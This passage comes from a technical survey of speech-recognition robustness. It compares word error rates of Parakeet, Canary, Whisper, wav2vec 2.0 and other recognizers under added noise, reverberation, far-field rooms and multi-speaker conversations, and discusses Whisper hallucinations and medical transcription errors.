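The speech often comes from LibriSpeech, a collection of volunteers reading public-domain books aloud. Its "test-clean" part has 2,620 utterances and about 52,600 words. The noise comes from a library such as MUSAN, which holds music, speech and assorted noises, or DEMAND, which holds recordings from places such as cars, kitchens and cafeterias. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2023) followed a typical procedure in *Efficient Sequence Transduction by Jointly Predicting Tokens and Durations*. For each test-clean utterance, they picked a random noise recording from MUSAN or the sound archive Freesound, cut or repeated it to match the utterance's length, and mixed it in at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 dB. The speech, the transcripts and the recognizer stay the same at every level, so any change in WER comes from the noise.

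The measured word error rate (WER) depends partly on chance, because a burst of noise may fall on a word or in a pause. In *Improving Noise Robustness of an End-to-End Neural Model for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Balam, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested QuartzNet, a convolutional recognizer with a CTC output, and averaged its results over 20 noisy copies of each test set at every SNR, with five random draws for each of four kinds of noise. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026) estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recomputing the WER on many random resamples of the test data. Many tests are small enough for this uncertainty to matter. A set of 300 LibriSpeech utterances contains about 6,000 words, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points is about six words.

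Some experiments set the amount of noise but not the SNR. In *Analyzing Robustness of End-to-End Neural Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajendran and Zou (2022) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a randomly chosen share of the audio samples. If the share is 10%, the average noise power is 0.1, so the SNR is 10 dB for speech with a typical sample value of 1 but −16 dB for speech with a typical value of 0.05. HuBERT, another self-supervised encoder, withstood the noise better than wav2vec 2.0. However, they compared a large HuBERT with a base-sized wav2vec 2.0, so size may explain the difference.

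### Recognizers from 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA's report *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) gives word error rates for two current recognizers over an unusually wide range of noise levels. The two have similar Conformer-type encoders, but Parakeet uses a TDT decoder and Canary uses an attention decoder. The experiments add music and noise from MUSAN to speech from test-clean.

| SNR | Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 | Canary-1B-v2 |
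|---|---|---|
| 100 dB | 1.92% | 2.18% |
| 50 dB | 1.92% | 2.16% |
| 25 dB | 1.96% | 2.01% |
| 10 dB | 2.15% | 2.29% |
| 5 dB | 2.62% | 2.80% |
| 0 dB | 4.82% | 5.08% |
| −5 dB | 12.21% | 19.38% |

At 100 dB the noise has a hundred-thousandth of the amplitude of the speech, so the first row is effectively clean speech. At 10 dB both recognizers still do almost as well as without noise. Errors increase sharply only at around 0 dB and below. Between 0 and −5 dB, Parakeet's WER rises by a factor of two and a half and Canary's by a factor of almost four. The two systems differ in both size and decoder, so we can't tell from the table which of these makes Parakeet more robust.

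The 25 dB row is the most useful for comparison with attacks, because ordinary noise at that level is slightly louder than the perturbations in *TransferBreaker*. That noise raises Parakeet's word error rate by 0.04 percentage points, or about 20 words in the whole test set.

Canary even improves slightly as the SNR drops from 100 to 25 dB. NVIDIA's report attributes this to noisy training data, such as YouTube audio and parliamentary recordings with interpreters in the background. The gain is only about 90 words out of 52,600, and Parakeet does not show it. But *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), which tested four recognizers on medical speech, also found marginal improvements for some of them at high SNR, so the effect may be real.

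The audiobooks in test-clean are easy to recognize. Together AI, a company that hosts Parakeet, lists an average WER of 6.34% on the English benchmarks of the Open ASR Leaderboard, 7.12% with noise at 10 dB and 8.23% at 5 dB. If all three averages cover the same benchmarks, noise at 5 dB adds 1.9 points there, compared with 0.7 points on test-clean. The relative increases are much closer. At 10 dB, WER rises by 12% on both, and at 5 dB it rises by 30% on the benchmarks and 36% on test-clean.

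*Too Good to Be True* (2026) compared speech recognizers with human annotators on noisy speech and on the output of speech enhancement programs. An earlier Parakeet model and several Whisper models transcribed more words correctly than the annotators in every setting.

A recognizer's rank on clean speech can change in noise. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) mixed babble into spoken test questions at 0 to 15 dB. It compared pipelines in which Whisper transcribes the audio and a language model reads the transcript with speech language models that take in the audio directly. When classifying sentences as positive or negative, Google's Gemini was right 90.4% of the time on clean audio, 2.0 points ahead of one of the Whisper pipelines. At 0 dB, its accuracy fell to 80.2%, 5.6 points behind that pipeline.

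*When De-noising Hurts* reported nearly the opposite ranking. Of its four recognizers, Gemini was among the two least affected by noise, and Whisper worsened most, by 9.7 points on a semantic variant of WER under the loudest Gaussian noise. The two results need not conflict, because the noise, speech and measure all differed. Calling Whisper or Gemini "robust to noise" means little without specifying the type of noise and the task.

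### Transducers and Conformers

Xu and colleagues compared a plain RNN-T with their new TDT. An RNN-T advances one vector at each blank, but a TDT outputs two sets of probabilities at each step, one for the next piece of text and one for how many vectors to move forward. The forward recursion for the transcript's total probability therefore also sums over these jumps. In the noise test, the TDT could jump up to eight vectors, or 0.32 seconds, at a time.

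Xu and colleagues compared an RNN-T recognizer with a TDT recognizer. Both had a Conformer encoder and were trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. On clean speech, their word error rates were nearly equal, at 2.14% for the RNN-T and 2.11% for the TDT. Adding more noise widened this gap but barely changed the TDT's decoding time.

They give no reason for the difference, but another of their experiments suggests one. On synthetic recordings in which a voice repeats digits three to five times, two RNN-T recognizers had WERs of 60% and 65%, while the TDT had 5.8%. A plain transducer stays at the same vector after writing "seven", and its prediction network keeps track of only the last few words, so it can hardly distinguish the state after five sevens from the state after six. It may therefore write the word over and over, or move on too soon and leave out some of the repeats. A TDT almost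 always jumps forward after writing a word. Long stretches of unclear sound might cause similar errors in an RNN-T, though nobody has shown that this happens in noise.

Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, give the most detailed recent figures for small Conformers. To run speech recognition on a five-dollar microcontroller, they adapted two of NVIDIA's Conformer recognizers, one with a transducer decoder and one with a CTC output. They tested both by mixing DEMAND recordings into 300 test-clean utterances, and made babble by combining four LibriSpeech speakers. They ran the same test on Whisper tiny, Moonshine tiny (a small recognizer for phones and laptops) and Vosk small, which uses the older design with separate parts.

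| Noise | Conformer transducer | Conformer CTC | Whisper tiny | Moonshine tiny | Vosk small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.6% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| Car, 5 dB | 2.7% | 3.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 9.3% |
| Kitchen, 5 dB | 3.3% | 4.7% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Living room, 5 dB | 4.2% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 15.1% |
| Cafeteria, 10 dB | 3.9% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 14.4% |
| Cafeteria, 5 dB | 7.2% | 9.5% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 24.7% |
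| Babble, 10 dB | 8.4% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 36.7% |
| Babble, 5 dB | 25.9% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 37.3% | 70.9% |

The transducer made 29% fewer errors than the CTC version on clean speech and 24% fewer in the cafeteria at 5 dB, but only 6% fewer in the loudest babble. In that babble, a separate language model helped the CTC version more, cutting its WER from 27.6% to 24.7%. This would make sense if the encoder fails to capture some words in noise that loud, because the decoder can then only guess them.

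Which recognizer copes best with noise depends on whether one compares absolute or relative increases in WER. In cafeteria noise at 5 dB, WER rises by 6.0 points for the Conformer with CTC and by 6.7 points for Whisper tiny, but it grows by a factor of 2.7 for the Conformer and only 2.2 for Whisper. The Conformer starts from a lower WER partly because its training data included LibriSpeech.

Katkov and colleagues tested Conformer recognizers, QuartzNet and several sizes of Whisper without adapting any of them. They added white noise and DEMAND recordings of offices, cafés and traffic to short crowd-sourced recordings in English, Italian and German from the Common Voice collection. Larger models were generally more robust. Recognition was also more stable in Italian and German than in English, possibly because spelling in those languages follows pronunciation more closely, which would make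 it easier to spell a word partly masked by noise. However, the recognizers' training data also differ between languages, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

### Why noises of equal power do unequal damage

In the *Oído* tests, car noise at 5 dB adds less than 0.3 points to the Conformers' WER, while cafeteria noise at the same level adds 4.7 to 6.0 points and babble adds more than 20. For all five recognizers, babble even at 10 dB causes more errors than cafeteria noise at 5 dB.

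Much of this comes from masking. In a spectrogram, noise hides a cell (one frequency band at one moment) when it is much stronger there than the speech. If a noise puts all its power into 8 of the 80 bands, nine tenths of the cells stay clear however loud it gets. A noise with the same total power but the same spectrum as speech overlaps the speech in every band. Car noise resembles the first kind because most of its power is at low frequencies. This fits the first-order theory, in which noise has no effect in directions that the recognizer's loss doesn't depend on.

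Katkov and colleagues estimated the glimpse proportion, the share of speech that remains locally audible, for different noises and SNRs. They used it to judge whether recognizers fail in extreme noise because of their own limits or because too little speech is still audible. Human listeners also depend on the parts of the speech that remain audible. *Too Good to Be True* found that people's accuracy on individual utterances correlated closely with that of Parakeet and several Whisper models, with coefficients of 0.81 to 0.87.

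Competing speech masks the target voice and can also mislead the recognizer, because it contains real vowels and consonants, which the recognizer has learned to turn into text. Often only loudness distinguishes the person the recognizer should transcribe. In four-talker babble at 5 dB, each interfering voice is about 11 dB weaker than the target if the four are equally loud. A single interfering voice at 0 dB is as loud as the target, so loudness no longer distinguishes them.

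Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Wav2vec-Switch*, compared how background speech and other background sounds affect a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer. With music and noise from MUSAN added to test-clean at an SNR of 5 to 10 dB, the WER was 8.2%. With MUSAN speech at the same level, it was 25.7%. At 0 to 5 dB, the WER rose to 11.0% with music and noise and to 54.7% with speech. Some of this gap comes from pretraining, when they mixed music and noise into the audio but left out background speech so that the network would not confuse it with the voice it was supposed to represent.

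Words in the background are not the only thing that makes noise difficult. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Noise-Robust Self-Supervised Pre-Training Model Based Speech Representation Learning*, tested wav2vec 2.0 networks on seven types of noise from Freesound, with 120 utterances for each type and level. These networks are small and learned from only 100 hours of speech, so their error rates belong to the history of the subject. The ranking of the noises is still informative. For a network trained only on clean transcribed speech, without pretraining, the WERs were:

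| Noise | 5 dB | 10 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 27.1% | 22.8% | 14.8% |
| Metro | 54.4% | 48.6% | 28.2% |
| Traffic | 57.8% | 48.6% | 33.3% |
| Café | 68.9% | 58.1% | 34.8% |
| Air conditioner or vacuum cleaner | 79.6% | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| Airport or station | 80.6% | 72.7% | 48.8% |
| Babble | 93.1% | 84.9% | 58.0% |

Babble again caused the most errors. Noise from air conditioners and vacuum cleaners caused more errors than café noise, although it contains no words. A likely reason is that their hiss covers many frequencies and never pauses, while the clatter and talk in a café leave gaps. Car noise at 0 dB produced a WER of 34.1%, compared with 58.0% for babble at 20 dB, although the car noise had a hundred times as much power relative to the speech.

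### Training on noisy speech

The obvious remedy is to add noise to the training data. Zhu and colleagues tried this at two stages, pretraining on untranscribed audio and fine-tuning on transcribed speech. In the table, "noisy" means mixed with Freesound noise at 0 to 25 dB unless otherwise noted. The training and test noises are different recordings of the same seven types.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Clean | Car, 5 dB | Traffic, 5 dB | Babble, 5 dB |
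|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | 11.0% | 27.1% | 57.8% | 93.1% |
| None | Noisy | 25.0% | 30.3% | 44.8% | 70.8% |
| Clean | Noisy | 14.0% | 19.0% | 34.2% | 58.3% |
| Noisy | Noisy | 13.5% | 17.0% | 27.9% | 47.4% |
| Noisy, from another library | Noisy | 16.1% | 18.2% | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Noisy, with clean targets | Noisy | 12.3% | 15.6% | 22.3% | 41.0% |

Without pretraining, training on noisy speech more than doubled the word error rate on clean speech and raised it even in car noise, apparently because 100 hours of audio were too few to learn both speech and noise. Pretraining removed most of this increase, and adding noise to the pretraining audio reduced errors further in every noisy condition.

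The last row is Zhu and colleagues' method. When ordinary wav2vec 2.0 pretraining uses a noisy recording, the correct sound units also contain noise, so the task doesn't train the network to separate noise from speech. Zhu and colleagues fed in a noisy and a clean copy of each recording. The network was trained to predict the clean copy's sound units from the noisy copy, and an extra loss term pulled the features of the two copies closer together.

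Rajendran and Zou saw something like this separation inside a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer fine-tuned on 960 hours of LibriSpeech. They ran clean and noisy versions of the same audio through it and measured the distance between the two sets of activations at each layer. The distance generally shrank from layer to layer, except at layer 11. Part of this shrinkage may reflect differences in the typical size of activations between layers.

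Wang and colleagues put noise only into the pretraining, which covered all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, and fine-tuned on 100 hours without added noise. Their own method, wav2vec-Switch, also processes an original and a noisy copy of each recording. Each copy has to predict its own sound units and, with a weight of 0.3 in the loss, those of the other copy. For this to work, the random choices inside the network, such as which stretches to hide, must be identical for both copies. These are the WERs without a language model:

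| Pretraining | Test-clean, original | Test-clean, noisy (5–10 dB) | Test-other, original | Test-other, noisy (5–10 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original audio | 5.9% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 33.1% |
| With music and noise added | 6.1% | 8.2% | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| wav2vec-Switch | 5.8% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 18.4% |

Test-other is the harder half of the LibriSpeech test data. Adding noise to the pretraining audio nearly halved the errors on noisy test-clean but raised the error rate on the original recordings by 0.2 points. The switching technique cut errors by a further 11%. An external language model helped much more, reducing the error rate from 8.2% to 3.4%, and left wav2vec-Switch only 0.1 points ahead.

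The benefit of switching shrank when the test noise differed from the training noise. On test-clean it was still 12% for music and noise at 0 to 5 dB, a level outside the training range. It fell to 7% for competing speech at 5 to 10 dB and to 4% at 0 to 5 dB, where the WER remained above 50%. Wang and colleagues did not test the network pretrained on original audio under these mismatched conditions, so it is unclear how much training on music and noise helps against competing speech.

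The wav2vec-Switch paper also reports results on CHiME-4, which contains recordings of people reading newspaper sentences on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions. After further pretraining and fine-tuning on CHiME-4 material, wav2vec-Switch had a WER of 16.5%, compared with 17.9% for the version that used only added noise. With a language model, the figures were 6.6% and 7.0%. The advantage was about as modest on speech recorded in noisy places as on artificial mixtures.

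Balam and colleagues started from a QuartzNet trained on 6,268 hours of speech and fine-tuned it on the same speech, with MUSAN and Freesound noise in a fifth of the examples. The WER on test-clean rose only from 3.86% to 3.98%, and the fine-tuned recognizer did better at low SNRs, although the test noise came from a different library. In a separate experiment, every altered example contained echo, and they varied the share of altered examples. The WER on clean speech was 4.0% with 30% altered and 4.3% with 70%. It jumped to 72.9% when they altered every example, evidently because the recognizer no longer encountered clean speech in training. Altering every example hardly improved results on recordings from distant microphones beyond what the smaller shares had achieved.

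Fine-tuning on clean speech can make a recognizer worse in noise. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez used clean read speech to fine-tune their Conformer to process audio in short chunks. Its average WER over 14 test conditions, mostly noise and echo, rose from 7.5% to 8.9%, even when the model had access to the whole utterance. After 8,000 more training steps with MUSAN noise, music, babble and simulated echo, the average fell to 6.2%. The test noises came from DEMAND and the babble from LibriSpeech speakers, so the gain extended beyond the training library. The noise training raised WER by 0.1 points on test-clean and 0.6 on test-other. When the recognizer worked in chunks of 1.28 seconds, the average was 9.0%. Its WER on clean speech rose by a similar proportion, so losing later context seems to hurt about equally with and without noise.

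The trade-off is harsher for languages with little training data. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper models on Javanese and Sundanese, with and without noise in the training data, and tested them from −20 to 20 dB. The smallest Whisper, in one of the two languages, had these WERs:

| Training | −20 dB | −10 dB | 0 dB | 5 dB | 10 dB | 20 dB | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 121.8% | 148.9% | 101.5% | 84.0% | 72.2% | 63.2% | 60.4% |
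| Noisy | 108.6% | 108.6% | 90.9% | 80.0% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 65.1% |

Training on noisy speech helps at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 dB and below, and hurts at 10 dB and above. The version trained on clean speech also has its highest WER at −10 dB, well above the ratio at which noise completely masks the speech. The decoder may hallucinate most when some speech is still audible, and less when almost none is.

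### What artificial mixtures leave out

People speak louder in noise, and the pitch and timing of their speech change, which phoneticians call the Lombard effect. In *Robust speech recognition*, a thesis on Czech, Boril recorded speakers in quiet and in simulated noise and studied how the differences affect recognition. Most earlier studies had people read aloud in noise with no sign of whether anyone understood them. Boril added a communication task, because the need to be understood is part of why people change their speech.

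Artificial mixtures add noise to speech recorded in quiet. In a real café, the speaker would talk louder, which would raise the SNR but might also make the voice less like the speech in the training data. Artificial mixtures miss both effects because the experimenter sets the SNR and the speaker never had to talk over the noise. CHiME-4 avoids part of this problem because its speakers were in the noise, though they read prepared sentences to a device.

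Most mixtures also lack reverberation, and speech can be much harder to recognize with both noise and reverberation than either alone would suggest. In the *Oído* tests, kitchen noise at 10 dB raised the Conformer transducer's WER from 2.5% to 3.0%. Adding 0.6 seconds of simulated reverberation to the noisy speech raised it to 10.4%.

Recognizers may also have adapted to the public test sets themselves. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, tested 11 open recognizers on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches. About 3% of the words in its reference transcripts are disputed. The six recognizers with the lowest WERs reproduced 18% to 30% of the transcripts' apparent errors, writing what the transcript had instead of what the speaker said. Those with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. When a generic synthetic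 voice read the same sentences, many recognizers made these errors much less often.

They also silenced spoken numbers and checked whether the recognizers transcribed them anyway. On the public test sets, including LibriSpeech, the top recognizers restored about 40% of the missing numbers, and several restored a slightly larger share there than on newly collected recordings. A loud noise that hides a word creates much the same situation, so a recognizer that fills in the word because it has learned features of the test set will seem more robust to noise than it is.

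The bias can also make a test overstate the harm from noise. Added noise stopped some recognizers from reproducing the transcript errors, while others continued even with noise and echo. For the first group, part of the measured rise in WER would come from losing an unfair advantage on the clean recordings. Lebryk and colleagues could not establish how recognizers come to reproduce the errors. Overlap between speakers does not explain it, because recognizers reproduced errors no more often for speakers who also appear in VoxPopuli's training data. Lebryk and colleagues warn that the problem extends to newer robustness tests made by distorting public recordings, such as Speech Robust Bench.

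A model may also have been trained on noise from the same library as the test noise. The test noise for Parakeet and Canary came from MUSAN, which is also common in training data, including the data Balam and colleagues used at NVIDIA for QuartzNet. As an indication of the possible effect, Zhu and colleagues reported a WER of 47.4% in babble at 5 dB when the pretraining noise came from the same library as the test noise, and 52.1% when it came from another.

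## Tests in real and simulated rooms, and reports from deployed systems

Mixing noise into clean recordings usually leaves out the room's effect on the sound, although many people speak to recognizers from across a room. *Treble10* (2025), a dataset of simulated rooms, calls this far-field use. Speaking into a phone is near-field use, because sound straight from the mouth dominates.

### Distance and movement

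The direct sound of a voice drops by about 6 dB each time the talker's distance from the microphone doubles, while the echo stays at roughly the same level throughout an ordinary room. If a talker steps back from half a metre to four metres, the direct sound therefore drops by about 18 dB relative to the echo.

Suppose a consonant comes a tenth of a second after a vowel and is 20 dB weaker. The talker is far enough away that the vowel's echo starts out as loud as the vowel. With a reverberation time of 0.6 seconds, the echo has faded by only 10 dB when the consonant arrives, so it is still 10 dB louder than the consonant. With a reverberation time of 0.3 seconds, the echo has faded by 20 dB and is as loud as the consonant.

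Acousticians describe echo with C50, the ratio in decibels of the sound energy that arrives within the first 50 milliseconds to the energy that arrives later. Saini and colleagues report an average C50 of 5.3 dB at an average distance of 4 metres in the simulated rooms of the FFASR benchmark. The worst case is −7.8 dB, which means the late echo carries six times as much energy as the early sound.

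When the talker walks around, the impulse response changes during the sentence. If s is the dry speech and h(t, τ) is the strength at time t of the copy delayed by τ, the microphone receives

y(t) = sum over τ of [ h(t, τ) × s(t − τ) ]

When the talker stands still, h depends only on the delay τ, but when the talker moves, h also changes over time, so the balance between direct sound and echo can shift from one word to the next.

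### The FFASR benchmark

For FFASR, Saini and colleagues had 15 people read 80 sentences each in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes. They discarded about a quarter of the recordings for slips and defects, leaving 889. They then simulated 14 furnished rooms, including living rooms, classrooms and restaurants, and placed one talker and one or two noise sources in each scene. Finally, they simulated a consumer device's microphone, including its faint hiss.

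The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) at the microphone depends on the room and everyone's position in it, so the researchers measured the SNR of each finished mixture and sorted the mixtures into three bands. The table gives word error rates (WERs) for the 15 leading recognizers of the 24 tested.

| Condition | SNR | Mean WER, talker still | Lowest to highest WER, talker still | Mean WER, talker moving |
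|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close up, no room or noise | – | 4.4% | 3.8–5.4% | – |
| High SNR | 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7–15.1% | 11.5% |
| Middle SNR | 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9–29.5% | 23.2% |
| Low SNR | −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4–57.0% | 43.5% |

The recognizers performed nearly the same close up, but almost 30 points separated the best from the worst at low SNR. Heavily compressed versions of Whisper and the smallest Canary models kept up with the others on clean speech but did worst in the noisiest rooms. Well-trained transducers and large speech language models held up better.

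These error rates are much higher than those for mixtures without echo. In NVIDIA's tests, noise at 10 dB barely raised Parakeet's WER, but the FFASR average at 8 to 12 dB is nearly five times the close-up figure. Echo probably explains much of the difference, since simulated reverberation also more than tripled the WER of a small Conformer in kitchen noise. However, 13 of the 15 FFASR talkers are not native English speakers, and noise may raise error rates more for accented speech.

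The table does not separate the effect of the room from that of the noise, because the step from close-up speech to the high-SNR band adds both. The three bands may also differ in echo. Speech from a distant talker is weaker at the microphone, so the low-SNR band probably contains more distant speech and therefore more echo.

Movement added 1.3 points to the average WER at high SNR, 2.7 in the middle band and 2.2 at low SNR. Saini and colleagues had expected the increase to keep growing as the noise got louder. They suggest that at low SNR the noise already causes most of the errors and hides the effect of movement. The moving and still conditions are matched by SNR band, not clip by clip, so these figures describe an average trend.

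To check the simulation, Saini and colleagues compared 44 impulse responses measured in one office, at three levels of reverberation, with simulations of the same positions. The simulated office was slightly easier for recognizers than the real one. Mean WER was 27.7% with the simulated responses and 29.0% with the measured ones, and the team's 95% interval for the mean difference runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points. The team nevertheless interprets the differences as roughly averaging out to zero. For some less robust recognizers outside the leading 15, the gap was as large as 12.7 points.

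Seven of the eight authors work for Treble Technologies, which sells the simulation software used in the test. They therefore have a commercial interest in concluding that simulation can replace measurement, and their evidence for this comes from a single office. The finding that errors rise sharply depends less on that conclusion, because if the 14 simulated rooms are also slightly too easy, real rooms would produce even more errors. FFASR also avoids the problem of recognizers adapting to public test sets, because its speech is new and its test audio stays private.

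### Meetings and dinner parties

The CHiME challenges use recordings of real conversations. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the seventh and eighth rounds, in which nine teams submitted 32 systems. The hardest recordings are of dinner parties where four people talk for over two hours and move between rooms, with 24 microphones around them.

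The score is a stricter form of WER. The scoring program matches each speaker in the output to a real speaker so as to minimize errors, and it counts a word as correct only if the output places it near the time it was spoken. The best systems still had error rates above 30% on the dinner parties, while the best result on office meetings was about 11%. Most of these systems combined several recognizers, and nearly all first used the microphone arrays to separate the voices, so the figures do not describe a single end-to-end network.

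Noise and echo cause only some of these errors. When the organizers of the seventh round gave the systems the times at which each person spoke, error rates on the dinner party recordings fell noticeably. A system that miscounts the speakers also separates their voices badly, which leaves the recognizer with damaged audio. One team had tuned its system so closely to dinner parties that the system found too many speakers in two-person interviews.

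The ninth round, in 2026, made overlapping speech the main difficulty. *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions with up to eight people holding up to four conversations around one table. A panoramic camera with a built-in microphone sat in the middle and recorded them from 0.5 to 2 metres away. Systems had to transcribe each person separately, and audio-only baselines had WERs above 100%. This may be because words they pick up from a neighbour count as insertions.

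Video of the speakers' faces helped a great deal. The best baseline that used it had a WER of 49.9% on the development recordings. In *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*, Klement, Polok and colleagues (2026) combined Parakeet with a lip-reading network and reached 33.7%. On the final evaluation recordings, their WER was 0.16 points higher than the winning team's.

Two side experiments show how much factors other than noise matter. Cutting the recordings into the stretches where an automatic detector found the person speaking doubled the WER to 67.9%, because many of the pieces were much shorter than the 50-second segments used in training. A version trained only on artificially overlapped speech, with no recordings from the challenge, still reached 37.9%, so the system evidently learned much of what it needed from artificial mixtures.

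Nobody controlled the noise level in these conversations, so their error rates can't be plotted on a curve of WER against SNR. They do show that recognizers with WERs near 2% on audiobooks can get a third of the words wrong at a real dinner table.

### Invented text

In the low-SNR band of FFASR, the two smallest Whisper models tested had WERs of 117% and 137%, although both stayed below 10% on clean speech. A WER of 137% requires at least 37 inserted words for every 100 spoken. Saini and colleagues found repeated phrases and made-up sentences in the outputs for stretches of audio that were very quiet or contained only noise.

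Loud noise is not the main trigger of hallucinations. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) added non-speech sounds to 80 short recordings that Whisper large-v3 had transcribed correctly. They placed the sounds before the speech, after it or on both sides, at an SNR of 9 dB. In half of the tests, noise also ran underneath the speech. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a loop or a phrase from a list of known hallucinations.

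| Length of added sound | Hallucinations, speech left clean | Hallucinations, noise under the speech too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 second | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% | 46.1% |

Longer stretches without speech made hallucination far more common, while noise under the speech made almost no difference. Pure silence triggered hallucination in 17.1% of files, and sounds triggered it in 21.1%. In another test, with new sounds, Whisper's WER was 104.8%, but it fell to 8.0% when a separate program first removed all non-speech audio.

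Barański and colleagues call such sounds "accidental" adversarial examples. Like an attack, they can produce a fluent false sentence, but nobody chooses the sentence. When the team gave Whisper 301,317 clips without speech, it output text for 40.3% of them, and about 35% of those outputs were "thank you" or "thanks for watching". Both phrases are common in the online videos whose transcripts Whisper was trained on.

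Other tests of the same model found much higher rates. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, report a rate of 86.9% on their non-speech clips. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found words in the output for 89.9% of assorted sounds, 97.0% of music clips and 61.9% of recordings of near-silence. If a lone full stop counts as output, Zolkepli's three figures are all 100%. The sounds, decoder settings and counting rules differ between tests, so none of these percentages is a general hallucination rate for Whisper.

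The rate in ordinary recordings is much lower. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips on which a model got stuck in a loop or wrote words where a speech detector found no speech. Such clips made up 54.7% of AudioSet, a collection of video sound with heavy background noise, 2.9% of meetings recorded from a distance, 0.4% of conference calls, and 0.01% of carefully prepared read speech. Most test sets contain only segments cut to fit the speech, which removes the pauses where hallucinations tend to occur.

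Zolkepli attributes the problem to Whisper's decoder, which works as a language model guided by the audio. When the audio gives little evidence of what was said, the decoder produces text that was common in training. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that even when the output is a confident sentence, the decoder's internal activations contain enough information for a simple linear classifier to tell speech from non-speech.

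Training a recognizer on clips whose correct transcript is empty makes it write less text, sometimes so much less that it misses real speech. One Whisper model trained partly on such clips wrote words for only 9.3% of the assorted sounds in Zolkepli's test, but it also recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Adding training clips in which a voice actually says "thank you for watching" and similar phrases improved both results. A recognizer that never writes anything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only non-speech audio.

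Other recognizers also output text when there is no speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three recent Chinese systems, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, did so for 25% to 29% of noise-only files, though the team may have tested versions it had fine-tuned on whispered speech.

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognizers on 57,390 segments of real speech from company earnings calls and picked 3,611 on which the transcripts disagreed most. Human annotators then marked any text that did not correspond to sounds in the audio. They found hallucinations in 23.8% of the transcripts from Whisper large-v3, 33.6% from Canary and 33.7% from Parakeet. These rates are far higher than normal because the segments were chosen for disagreement. Across all 57,390 segments, the marked errors, including loops, occur in at least 1.5% of the transcripts from Whisper large-v3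 and 2.1% from Parakeet.

Parakeet, which has a transducer decoder, also hallucinated, so hallucination is not limited to attention decoders. It looped in 0.2% of transcripts, less often than any of the other models, and ten stock phrases made up 83% of its hallucinations. Most were minor insertions, but a language model rated more than a quarter as severe distortions of the meaning.

### Medical transcription

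Fortune (2024) reported that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool to transcribe consultations, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Software developers said the invented text tends to appear during pauses, background sounds or music, which agrees with the laboratory results.

In the best-known count of hallucinations, Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 ten-second interview segments through Whisper (described in Healthcare Brew, 2024). Many of the interviews were with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. Whisper hallucinated in 187 segments, or 1.4%, while four commercial services, including Google's and Amazon's, did not hallucinate in any. According to Zolkepli's summary, 38% of the hallucinations were harmful, for example because they described violence, and speakers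 with longer pauses were affected more often.

Competing talk may cause more trouble in clinics than equipment noise. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products that turn consultations into notes and rated all six excellent at leaving out background noise. But two did poorly with several speakers, and one did poorly with interruptions. The ratings are for the finished notes, in which a language model may already have corrected some errors in the transcript.

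A transcription error in a noisy clinic is not necessarily due to noise. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eight transcription systems on 100 surgical case reports read aloud by one person in a controlled setting. Depending on the system, between 30% and 68% of the transcripts contained at least one error that could mislead a clinician. Measuring what noise adds to that baseline requires comparing clean and noisy versions of the same conversation.

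Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, made this comparison with 272 practice consultations between clinicians and actors. They added recorded noise, transcribed each version with Whisper large-v3 and had a language model write a clinical note from each transcript. Mild background noise from places such as offices and cafeterias raised the WER by only 0.71 points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes from 13.6% without added noise.

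A few wrong words can do this. In one example, two hours of pain became two days, and in another, the transcript dropped the "don't" from a patient's statement about not seeing a rash. Errors matter less in office meetings, where Cornell and colleagues found that some systems with error rates above 50% led to summaries about as good as those from the most accurate systems. One weakness of the safety figures is that a language model graded the notes, although it compared them with facts that physicians had checked.

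## Attack experiments on a single recognizer and a single recording

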